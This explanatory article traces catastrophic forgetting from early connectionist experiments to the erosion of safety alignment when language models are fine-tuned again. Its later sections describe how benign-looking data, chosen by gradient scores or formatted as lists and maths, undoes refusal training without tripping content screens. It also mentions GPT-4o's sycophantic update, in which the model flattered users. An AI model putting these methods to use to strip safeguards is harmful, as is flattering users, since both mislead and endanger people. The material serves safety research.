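# Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks and the repeated updating of aligned language models

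## Connectionist networks and the training of language models

Catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting, is the abrupt and severe loss of earlier learning when a neural network learns something new. Cognitive scientists encountered it at the end of the 1980s in small networks built to model human memory. The same problem now bears on the safety of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer trains such a model to be honest and helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. The developer, a paying customer, or a stranger who has downloaded a copy may then train it further. Each round of training changes the numbers that store the results of earlier training. Whether the model keeps behaving well depends partly on how networks store what they learn, which researchers have studied for almost forty years.

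### A network small enough to work by hand

A connectionist network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, which is a number, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. Everything the network has learned is in its weights. In the simplest networks, a unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection between them, and adds up the results. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) presents a model of memory along these lines, in which the units excite and inhibit one another through modifiable connections.

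Suppose a network has four input units and one output unit, which represents whether an animal likes onions (+1 for yes, −1 for no, 0 for unknown). The input pattern is (+1, +1, +1, +1) for chimpanzees and (+1, +1, +1, −1) for gorillas. The first three units represent features that the two apes share, and the fourth represents one on which they differ. This is a distributed representation, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines by two properties: each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. The example of apes that like onions also comes from that paper, but the numbers here are invented.

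Start with all four weights at zero and teach the network that chimpanzees like onions. The output is 0 and the target is +1, so the error, target minus output, is 1. A standard learning procedure, the delta rule, changes each weight by

Δw = ε × error × activation of the input unit

where ε is the learning rate. With ε at 0.25, every weight rises to 0.25, and the output for chimpanzees becomes 4 × 0.25 = 1. One trial was enough.

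The delta rule is a simple case of gradient descent. If the squared error is pictured as the height of a landscape in which each weight is one direction, the gradient points uphill and the rule takes a step downhill. The length of the step depends on the learning rate. Networks with hidden layers of units between input and output also need backpropagation to work out each weight's share of the error, but they take the same kind of step.

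When the network is given the gorilla pattern, on which it has not been trained, its output is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. The network has generalized, much as a person who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do. This requires no separate process of analogy, because the gorilla pattern uses the same weights that changed for chimpanzees. According to the textbook chapter *Learning in PDP Models*, the output for an untrained pattern changes in proportion to its similarity to the trained one. This similarity is measured by the normalized dot product, which is the sum of the unit-by-unit products of the two input patterns, divided by the number of units. It is 0.5 for the two apes but 0 for chimpanzees and the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1), so training on chimpanzees does not change the output for that pattern.

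Suppose the network must then learn that gorillas hate onions. The target is −1, the output is 0.5 and the error is −1.5. One more step of the delta rule brings the gorilla output to exactly −1, but it also lowers the chimpanzee output from 1 to 0.25. The network has lost three quarters of what it learned about chimpanzees, even though that fact hasn't changed. It could have stored both facts, since the weights (0, 0, 0, 1) give the right answer for each ape. But the error on gorillas contains no information about chimpanzees, so a step that corrects the gorilla output can make the chimpanzee output wrong.

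Hinton and colleagues wrote that generalization is harmful when the task is to memorize unrelated items exactly, and is then called interference. Input patterns with no overlap would prevent interference, but they would also prevent generalization. They expected the damage to be small, because many tiny weight changes that all help the new item should mostly cancel out in their effect on unrelated ones. This was too optimistic, since experiments published in 1989 and 1990 found drastic forgetting after only a little new training (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2024).

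A lower learning rate reduces forgetting but also slows new learning. In the example, halving ε for the gorilla lesson halves the loss in the chimpanzee output, but the gorilla output also moves only half as far towards its target. The stability-plasticity problem is how to build a system that learns new things readily without losing old ones. Van de Ven and colleagues observe that methods which reduce forgetting often make a network worse at learning new material.

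### How a language model gets its training

A language model is a far larger network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. In pretraining, by far the longest stage, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model predicts a very large body of text well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which writes fluently and encodes a great deal of knowledge but has no settled way of responding to users.

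Post-training shapes how the model responds. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on example requests paired with good responses, using far less data than in pretraining. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as drawing out and formatting abilities the model already has, more than adding new ones. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and gradient steps make the highly rated kind more probable. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Alignment training is the part of post-training that gives the model its intended conduct, including honesty, helpfulness and refusal of harmful requests.

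Each of these stages starts from the weights the previous one produced, and there can be many stages before release. The *K2-Horizon* (2026) models, a recent open-source family, went through four stages of "mid-training" between pretraining and post-training, on about 1.9 trillion word fragments of more carefully chosen text. The flagship's post-training ended with an extra round of supervised fine-tuning to fill gaps that testing had exposed. The datasets usually shrink from stage to stage, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the final one as often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus. Alignment training is therefore a late and fairly small addition to a network that has already done most of its learning.

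### Who trains the model again after release

Some of the later training happens through a provider's service, where a customer uploads examples or a scoring rule and the provider runs the training and hosts the result. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI is closing the service to new users from May 7, 2026 and will end new training jobs for everyone on January 6, 2027. Other companies have been opening such services, mostly for models whose weights are public. Thinking Machines made its fine-tuning service, Tinker, generally available in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Two months later, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that its customers could train a Qwen model and one of OpenAI's open models against their own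 scoring rules (AWS, 2026).

Anyone with suitable hardware can also download open weights and train them without a provider. The main website for sharing such models is Hugging Face, which held 3,265,679 models on November 23, 2026, 441,895 of them tagged for text generation, according to *Spanner* (2026). Many are descendants of other models on the site. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced these family trees across 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One tree, which began with an IBM language model, had 147 members over five generations. The IBM model had eighteen direct offspring, and the remaining 128 models all descend from two of them, both fine-tunes. Many derivatives are only compressed copies, so not every link in such a tree is a round of training. But some models are fine-tunes of fine-tunes, and whoever makes the latest one may know little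 about the alignment training several steps back.

Developers also update their own models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within about a year. These updates may not have been applied successively to the same weights. OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, in which case each update would repeat the alignment training instead of building on it. Bengio and colleagues describe a different practice, in which developers keep large models current by continual fine-tuning so that abilities accumulate over successive rounds. Only the second practice puts old alignment training at risk from new learning. Companies seldom publish enough detail to show which practice they follow.

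Whoever trains the model must also decide how much of the network to change. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank adapter freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. The weights between two layers form a table, or matrix, W. The adapter adds to W the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and training changes only those two. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) used rank 8 on two of the matrices in each attention layer (the part of the model that relates words to one another) to create experimental families of fine-tuned models. An advantage of freezing W is that removing the adapter restores the old model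 exactly. While the adapter is in place, though, every input, old or new, passes through W plus the correction, so the old behaviour may be lost even though the old weights are intact.

### What "values" means for a model, and what experiments measure

A model has values if it has stable dispositions to judge and act in certain ways across situations, whether or not it has feelings or convictions. An honest model, for example, tells the truth even when a lie would please the user, in medical conversations as well as coding tasks.

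Researchers infer such dispositions from behaviour because they cannot read them directly from the weights. Hinton and colleagues made this point about memories, noting that every connection helps to store many patterns, so no pattern has a separate location. A model's answers to questions about its values are also behaviour, and training can change what a model says it values without changing how it acts. Researchers can find correlates of some dispositions in a model's internal activity, but they still have to check these against its behaviour.

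Most experiments on fine-tuning measure only whether the model refuses harmful requests. This measure is practical because lists of harmful requests are easy to find, refusals are easy to recognize, and researchers can compare a single number before and after an update. That number is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies.

The attack success rate can mislead badly on its own, because it is zero both for a model that refuses everything and for one that further training has left unable to produce coherent text. Studies therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, especially ones that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. If an update cuts the attack success rate from 5 to 2 percent while over-refusal climbs from 4 to 40 percent, the model has become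 more inclined to refuse, not better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A study that reports only one of the two rates cannot distinguish between these changes.

Safety tests can leave most of a model's behavior unmeasured, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, and no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it within days. Its early diagnosis was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal. So this was probably not a case of forgetting, but it is good evidence that a model can pass tests built around misuse while its behavior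 elsewhere gets worse.

### Alignment training as earlier learning

Alignment training corresponds to the small network's lesson about chimpanzees, and every later update corresponds to a lesson about gorillas, learned in the same weights. In *Continual Learning for Generative AI*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a standard measure of forgetting, which is the model's best score so far on the earlier task minus its current score. If a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests after alignment training, 90 percent after one update and 80 percent after the next, the forgetting is 15 points. They also describe the loss as compounding when a model learns one task after another. Experiments are needed to determine whether that holds for alignment, for which kinds of update, and what prevents it.

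The early research alone cannot settle these questions. Its networks had tens of units, whereas K2-Horizon's flagship has 375 billion weights, and random patterns overlap less in larger networks. For two random patterns of +1s and −1s over n units, the normalized dot product is typically about 1/√n away from zero, which is 0.5 for four units and less than 0.02 for four thousand. Overlap that small would cause very little interference, but a language model's patterns are not random. Pretraining gives related requests similar patterns, so the pattern for a student's chemistry question may well be close to the pattern for a poisoner's.

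The classic connectionist networks learned arbitrary lists, starting from weights that held no knowledge. A language model already has most of its knowledge when alignment training begins, including a great deal about what harm is and how people respond to it. New training that agrees with this knowledge might do little damage, but the effects of training that conflicts with it might spread well beyond the training examples.

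## Why new learning overwrites old in shared weights

The network that learned about apes had only four weights, so two facts unsurprisingly interfered with each other. In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen reported the same problem in a network with 2,600 connections and enough capacity for everything they wanted it to learn. They called it catastrophic interference. The explanation is simple, and it leads to a specific prediction about which kinds of later training should damage an aligned language model.

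### The addition facts and the word lists

McCloskey and Cohen's first task was single-digit addition. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network, which had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with every unit connected to all the units in the next layer. Twelve input units encoded each digit and four marked the operation. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, shifted one unit along from those for the previous digit, so 1 and 2 had two units in common. The plus sign switched on one unit, so 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 shared six of their seven active input units.

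The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it answered all of them correctly, McCloskey and Cohen trained it only on the 17 "twos" facts. They kept testing it on the ones, and counted an answer as correct if the output was closer to the right number than to any other. One pass through the twos cut the score on the ones from 100 percent to 57 percent, and a second cut it to 30 percent. The score fell to about 20 percent within five passes, 1 percent after ten, and zero by the fifteenth.

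Hetherington and Seidenberg found much the same when they repeated the experiment with two sets of 16 sums with none in common. Over five runs, the average number of ones facts the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five passes. Lack of capacity cannot explain this, because the same network learned all the sums without trouble when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them together from the start.

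Their second experiment allowed a direct comparison with people. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had asked volunteers to learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as *dax* and *regal*, and then to learn the same syllables with new adjectives. Psychologists call this the AB-AC design, because each A item is paired first with a B and later with a C. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually, and could still recall more than half of it after their performance on the second list had levelled off.

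McCloskey and Cohen gave their network the same kind of task and added a group of context units whose pattern indicated which list the question was about. In principle the network could use the context to keep the two answers apart, as a person does, but it failed to do so. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) report in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* that the network had lost virtually the whole first list before it gave a single correct answer on the second. When asked for a word from the first list, it tended to produce something close to the word from the second. McCloskey and Cohen tried different numbers of hidden units, different learning rates, extra training on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these solved the problem.

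Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, independently reached the same conclusion. He trained networks to reproduce their input and tested whether they could recognize items they had studied one after another. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones, and even one trial on a new item caused considerable forgetting. They also differed from people, who get better at telling studied items from new ones as they learn more. In the networks, this ability either declined with learning or went up and down. One likely reason is that a network trained to copy many patterns ends up copying almost anything, so an accurate copy no longer indicates that the item is familiar.

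### The arithmetic of interference

All of this follows from the way gradient descent changes weights. In a single output unit like the one in the ape example, the delta rule changes the weights by ε × e₂ × x₂ after an error e₂ on a new input x₂. The output for an old input x₁ therefore changes by

Δy₁ = ε × e₂ × (x₁ · x₂)

The last term, x₁ · x₂, is the dot product of the two inputs. It measures their overlap, this time without dividing by the number of units.

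Suppose the first input is (1, 1, 0) with a target of 1, and the second is (0, 1, 1) with a target of −1. Starting from zero with ε at 0.5, one training step on the first input gives the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the correct output of 1. These weights give 0.5 for the second input, so the error is −1.5. One step on the second input corrects it exactly and leaves the weights at (0.5, −0.25, −0.75). The first output falls from 1 to 0.25, a change of −0.75, as the formula predicts. The entire change comes from the middle weight, the only one that both inputs use. Yet the weights (1, 0, −1) would have satisfied both targets.

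The table below varies the second lesson to show what the damage depends on. In every row, the weights start at (0.5, 0.5, 0) and are updated once, at the same learning rate.

| Second input | Target | Overlap (x₁ · x₂) | Error | First output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

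In the second row the inputs overlap, but the network already gives the right answer, so its weights don't change. In the third row there is an error but no overlap. The last row is a milder case, in which the new training pushes the old output further in the direction it already had. That is an error if the output must be exactly 1, but it does no harm if the output is only read as yes or no.

A network with hidden layers has no exact formula of this kind, but an approximation holds for small steps. Let L_old be the loss on the old material, meaning a measure of the network's total error there, and L_new the loss on the new. A training step moves the weights against the gradient of L_new, so the old loss changes by about

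ΔL_old ≈ −ε × (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

where ∇ stands for the gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step improves the old material as well as the new. If they are at right angles, the old material is unaffected, and if they point in opposing directions it gets worse. Harm therefore requires overlap, which means that old and new items depend on the same weights. It also requires conflict, which means that they need those weights to move in opposite directions.

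When a network has learned the old material perfectly, the old gradient is zero and the approximation predicts no change. But the approximation leaves out a smaller term, through which the first step on the new material moves the old output off its target. From then on, the two gradients oppose each other. The zero gradient also explains why extra training on the first list did not help McCloskey and Cohen, since more lessons on an item hardly change the weights once its error is gone. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, observed that a network trained 1,000 times on an association forgets it just as quickly as one trained 100 times.

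In a network with a hidden layer, the overlap between hidden-layer patterns matters most. For the weights from the hidden layer to linear output units, an item's gradient is its output error multiplied by its hidden activations, with the sign reversed. The dot product of two items' gradients is therefore the dot product of their errors times the overlap between their hidden patterns. This fits French's claim, in the workshop paper *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, that forgetting is worst when high overlap in the hidden layer coincides with a large output error.

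The same reasoning suggests why the context units helped so little. When activations are 0 or 1, the units for *dax* contribute the same overlap whichever list is being learned, and a distinct context cannot reduce it. The hidden layer could have separated the lists by responding to combinations of word and context, but training on the first list did not push it to do so because the context never varied.

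Making the network larger does not help much either. In *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, Murre (1992) traced nearly all the interference in Ratcliff's first simulations to overlap in the hidden layer. He found that two shared active units can be enough to erase the earlier pattern almost completely. About half the hidden units respond to any given pattern. If they do so at random, two patterns share at least two active units 37 percent of the time in a layer of five units, and 98 percent of the time in a layer of twenty. When Murre compared layers of these two sizes, the larger one retained slightly less. Random patterns of +1s and −1s overlap less in larger networks because positive and negative products cancel, but activations between 0 and 1 produce no negative products.

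### Keeping representations apart

If overlap causes the damage, reducing overlap should limit it. A lookup table stores each item separately, so adding a new entry leaves the others intact, but it cannot generalize. French proposed semi-distributed representations as a compromise between a lookup table and a fully distributed network. Each item activates a few hidden units strongly and the rest hardly at all.

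He measured the overlap between two hidden patterns by taking the smaller of the two activations at each unit and averaging over the units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), this gives (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3. To reduce overlap, he added a training step called activation sharpening. It raises each activation A among the k most active hidden units to A + α(1 − A) and lowers every other activation to A − αA, where α is the sharpening factor. With α at 0.2, an activation of 0.9 rises to 0.92 and one of 0.2 falls to 0.16. The differences between the original and sharpened activations are then treated as errors and used to adjust the weights from the input to the hidden layer, so that the pattern is slightly sharper next time. Ordinary training follows, and the cycle repeats.

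French tried this in a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. After the network had learned eleven associations and then a twelfth, he picked one of the original eleven and counted how many training cycles the network needed to relearn it. A standard network needed 330 on average. Sharpening one unit cut this to 81 cycles and sharpening two cut it to 53, but sharpening three raised it to 175, and sharpening four or five brought no real benefit. Two is also the number one would expect from counting the available patterns, since eight units taken one at a time give only eight patterns, too few for eleven associations, while pairs give 28.

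Sharpening gives a real but limited benefit. French measured how quickly the network relearned an old item, not whether it had retained the item. He later reported that sharpening did not work for large data sets because there are too few sharp patterns to represent all the items. Murre also found that, in many situations, sharpened patterns within a single list are likely to overlap, and the network may then fail to learn the list at all.

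In 1990, Kortge attributed the interference to the learning rule. Standard backpropagation adjusts the weights from every active unit, including units that carry no new information. Kortge's network had to reproduce each input at its output, so any part it failed to reproduce was new to it. He called the difference between input and output the novelty vector, and made larger weight changes where it was larger.

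A simplified linear version shows why this can work. A copying network trained until it reproduces (1, 1, 0) returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) when given (0, 1, 1). This output is the part of the new pattern that resembles the old one. Subtracting it from the new pattern leaves the novelty vector, (−0.5, 0.5, 1). Its dot product with (1, 1, 0) is zero, so changing a unit's weights along it does not alter the unit's response to (1, 1, 0). The earlier single unit had weights (0.5, 0.5, 0). Correcting its error on the second input along the novelty vector, instead of along the input itself, gives (1, 0, −1) with a step of the right size. These weights satisfy both targets.

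Kortge's rule applies only to networks that copy their input. In the linear network with three inputs, it protects old learning perfectly, but each independent pattern learned reduces the network's capacity to learn more. After three such patterns, the network can copy any input, so nothing counts as new and learning stops.

### What less overlap costs

As the ape example showed, interference and generalization are the same effect in a single linear unit, so reducing one reduces the other. French concluded that the trade-off was inevitable and expected sharpening to reduce a network's ability to generalize. McClelland and colleagues objected to the early remedies in general for the same reason.

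The trade-off is exact for one linear unit but may be looser in networks with hidden layers, which can separate some items while leaving others close together. At the workshop that French summarized, Lewandowsky presented simulations in which semi-distributed representations greatly reduced interference without worsening generalization. This held for methods such as sharpening, which change only the weights and keep each hidden unit's response function unchanged, but models that narrow the range of inputs to which each hidden unit responds generalized less well.

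Several models of memory forget gradually, and all of them limit the overlap between items. Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory has a million storage locations and writes each item, a string of 1,000 bits, to about 1,000 of them. Two unrelated items share one location on average. New items do little harm to old ones until the memory holds somewhat fewer than 100,000 items. It then starts to lose old items and fails to store new ones. ALCOVE, a model of how people learn categories, has hidden units that respond only to inputs near their position. Widening their range increases interference.

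French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, also discusses two models, CHARM and TODAM, which store a pair of items by blending their patterns into a single trace. Both recode their inputs to reduce overlap, but existing memories also shape the trace of a new item, which preserves some generalization. Distributed storage alone therefore does not produce catastrophic forgetting. The severe cases occur in networks where most items use most of the weights and each correction depends only on the current item.

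### Whether arbitrary lists overstate the problem

Hetherington and Seidenberg thought that McCloskey and Cohen's training schedule was unrealistic, because children keep practising old sums while they learn new ones, and no school drops the ones for good before teaching the twos. When Hetherington and Seidenberg phased the ones out gradually, the network kept most of them. It also relearned the ones faster than it learned a fresh set, so the loss was not total. Their argument is a good defence of connectionist networks as models of how children learn. It is less reassuring for anyone who fine-tunes a language model on a new dataset alone, since that is the strictly blocked schedule they considered artificial.

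A stronger reply, from McClelland and colleagues, is that McCloskey and Cohen's word lists have no structure for a network to discover. The pairing of *dax* with *regal*, for example, is arbitrary, so learning it doesn't help a network learn the next pair. When the material does have structure, pretraining on a sample of it can greatly reduce the interference.

McCloskey and Cohen's network seems to have memorized the sums one by one rather than learning the structure of addition. In *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, Ruiz-Garcia (2022) trained a different kind of network on the ones and then the twos. It adds binary numbers column by column and learns only 16 parameters, which determine the digit to write and the digit to carry. Training on the ones reduced the error on both sets, and training on the twos then reduced it further on both, even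 though the ones were no longer part of the training. Every sum uses the same few parameters, so the two sets overlapped heavily, but they did not conflict because the same values suit both.

This is not a general cure, because Ruiz-Garcia built the column-by-column method into the network, and few tasks come with a known algorithm that a designer can supply. In a second test, which trained the network on one random sum at a time, its error on other sums rose at first and began to fall steadily only after about 400 steps, or some eight sums. Training on a new sum could still disturb the network's performance on others until it had found the rule.

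More recent work suggests that the contrast between forgetful networks and reliable people is also too simple. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave 305 people and a matching set of networks the same two tasks in succession. In each task, the learner had to place each of six plants on a circular dial, once for summer and once for winter. A fixed angle separated the two positions, so the winter position might always be 120 degrees clockwise from the summer one. The second task used new plants, and its angle was either the same as before or different by 30 or 180 degrees. The researchers then retested all the learners on the first six plants.

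When the angle changed by 30 degrees, networks learned the second task quickly but then applied the new angle to the old plants. When it changed by 180 degrees, they learned the second task more slowly but kept the first rule. People also showed more interference after the small change than after the large one, though the tendency was weaker than in the networks. The people who carried the rule over most readily to the new plants had more interference when they returned to the old ones, while others kept the tasks separate and gained less from what they already knew.

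The larger contradiction did less harm in these results, so damage does not simply grow with conflict. Each plant had its own input unit, so the inputs for the two tasks did not overlap. The overlap arose in the hidden layer. A similar rule led the network to reuse and alter its existing representation, whereas the opposite rule led it to build a separate one. How much two tasks overlap therefore depends partly on how the network represents the second task, and cannot be determined from a description of the data alone.

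### What this predicts for later fine-tuning

For a language model, the old loss can measure how far the model departs from its alignment training, for example on a set of dangerous requests that it should refuse. The new loss comes from whatever dataset the model is trained on next. Under the formula, the damage depends on how the gradients of these two losses relate to each other, regardless of whether a person would find anything objectionable in the dataset.

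Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of harmless examples, each pairing a chemistry question with a direct and complete answer. The questions probably have internal patterns close to those of dangerous chemistry questions, and every example makes a direct answer more likely, whereas refusal training made it less likely. Both conditions for damage are therefore present. A dataset of bomb-making requests paired with refusals should leave refusals intact because it agrees with the earlier training, even though it looks much more alarming. Its likely side effect is over-refusal, because harmless questions with similar patterns will also move towards refusal.

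A dataset on which the model already performs well should change it little, since small errors produce small weight updates. A dataset on an unrelated subject, such as converting dates between formats, should also do less damage than the chemistry questions. It may still do some, because each example teaches the model how to begin a reply, and the first few words often determine whether it refuses or complies.

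The plant experiment suggests another risk: data that call for a slightly different response in very similar situations may do more harm than data that call for a wholly different one, because the model can fit them by modifying what it has already learned. These changes add up over repeated updates. A series of datasets that all reward ready compliance would push the weights in the same direction each time, while the effects of unrelated datasets might partly cancel.

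A developer can test for this conflict before an update by computing the gradient on a sample of alignment examples and the gradient on the new data, then taking their dot product. The result is reliable only for a small step. Fine-tuning may take thousands of steps, and the model's representations shift along the way, so the developer would need to repeat the calculation during training. If overlap and conflict are what matter, a dataset can undo much of the alignment training even when a screen for harmful content flags none of its examples. Screening customers' datasets, the safeguard implied by the common-sense view that bad data make bad models, would therefore not be enough to protect a model.

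## Which kinds of later training weaken alignment

The best-known evidence that harmless data can weaken alignment is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023). The researchers fine-tuned two models that reliably refused harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public datasets of everyday requests paired with helpful answers. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain only text, and LLaVA-Instruct, which also contains images. After one pass through a dataset, each model answered 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of replies that received a 5.

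| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

Safety got worse in every case, and more for some subjects, such as malware and fraud, than for others. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their alignment training, or that helpfulness might be in tension with harmlessness. These explanations are largely compatible, because a tension between the two aims would make their gradients conflict, and conflicting gradients make new training overwrite old.

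Results for newer models vary much more. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on a cleaned version of Alpaca. On AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, the models' average harmfulness scores afterwards were 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00, where 1 means a clear refusal. Yet when Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned the related Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, its safety rating fell from about 5 to below 1 (higher is safer). Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. Both models complied with more harmful requests at the end than at the start, and the size of the increase depended largely on which task came last.

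How much fine-tuning weakens alignment depends on the model as well as the data. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the 2023 team, compares models fine-tuned on a dataset of dialogue summaries. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 to 23.4 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B. Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore still do serious damage, but the 2023 figures are a poor guide to how much a particular update will do.

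### Why some harmless data do more damage

If gradient conflict causes the damage, it should be possible to pick out the damaging examples in advance. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They computed the average gradient, g_harm, for ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and the average gradient, g_safe, for the same requests paired with safe ones. They then scored each harmless example z by its own gradient g(z):

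score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

A high score means that a training step on z should make harmful answers more likely relative to refusals. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples in Alpaca raised the model's attack success rate from 0 to 66.5 percent. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples raised it to 13.0 percent, and on the 100 lowest-scoring ones to 3.8 percent.

This is good evidence for the gradient account, though the result depends on both halves of the score. When He and colleagues ranked examples only by their similarity to g_harm, the bottom 100 did more damage than the top 100. The formula for a single small step does not explain why, and the researchers suspect that something else about the examples also affects safety.

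They also tried a method that needed less computation, which compared the model's internal patterns for harmless and harmful examples without using gradients. It worked even better on Alpaca, at 71.0 percent, but less well on Dolly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it ranked the examples in the wrong order, and the bottom 100 produced a rate of 47.3 percent while the top 100 produced only 18.3 percent. That fits the earlier argument that harm requires conflict as well as overlap, since comparing internal patterns measures only the overlap.

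Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or maths. Training on 100 randomly chosen list examples from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 39.4 percent, and training on 100 maths examples gave 56.3 percent. Rewriting the answers in a random sample as lists, without changing the requests, raised its rate from 13.0 to 55.5 percent. A screen for harmful content would not flag any of these examples.

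The examples chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat also damaged other models. The set chosen by internal patterns took Llama-3-8B to 57.0 percent, against 25.9 percent for a random set, and Gemma-7B to 49.3 percent, against 34.2. They seem to have less effect on more recent models. In one of their comparisons, Wang, Hu and colleagues used 100 Alpaca examples selected by this approach and found average harmfulness scores on AdvBench of 1.20 for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.04 for Qwen3-4B.

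Wang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach from finding the worst examples to scoring every example in a dataset. They first found a "danger direction", the direction the weights move when a model trains on harmful answers, and a "safety direction" in the same way. An example's risk score is how much further one training step on it moves the weights along the danger direction than along the safety direction. Raw scores were higher for examples with short answers, which were not always more harmful, so the researchers rescaled each update to a standard magnitude before scoring it.

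*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) disputes the idea that a few examples with strongly conflicting gradients cause most of the damage. It concludes that such outliers are sufficient to break safety but not necessary. On its account, the model still represents what is harmful, but fine-tuning disrupts the late layers that turn that representation into a refusal. Filtering out the highest-scoring examples may therefore reduce the damage without preventing it.

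### The first few words of a reply

The effect of lists makes more sense in light of where refusal training acts. A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The probability of a harmful response h to a request x is therefore a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Alignment training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. Suppose it cuts the probability of a compliant first token from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second factor at 0.8. The probability of the whole response then falls from 0.4 to 0.0008, which looks safe. But if later training restores the first factor to 0.5, the probability of the harmful response returns to 0.4.

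Qi, Panda and colleagues found that the aligned versions of Llama-2 and Gemma work much like this. When an aligned model was given a harmful answer to continue, its predictions differed sharply from its base model's over the first few tokens and much less after that. They also began the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", which reduced the rate of harmful replies from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma-7B, without any alignment training. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so alignment training could succeed by teaching little more than how to begin one.

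Ordinary alignment training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example responses don't start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever goes on to produce a harmful answer, so the scoring system has almost nothing to penalize.

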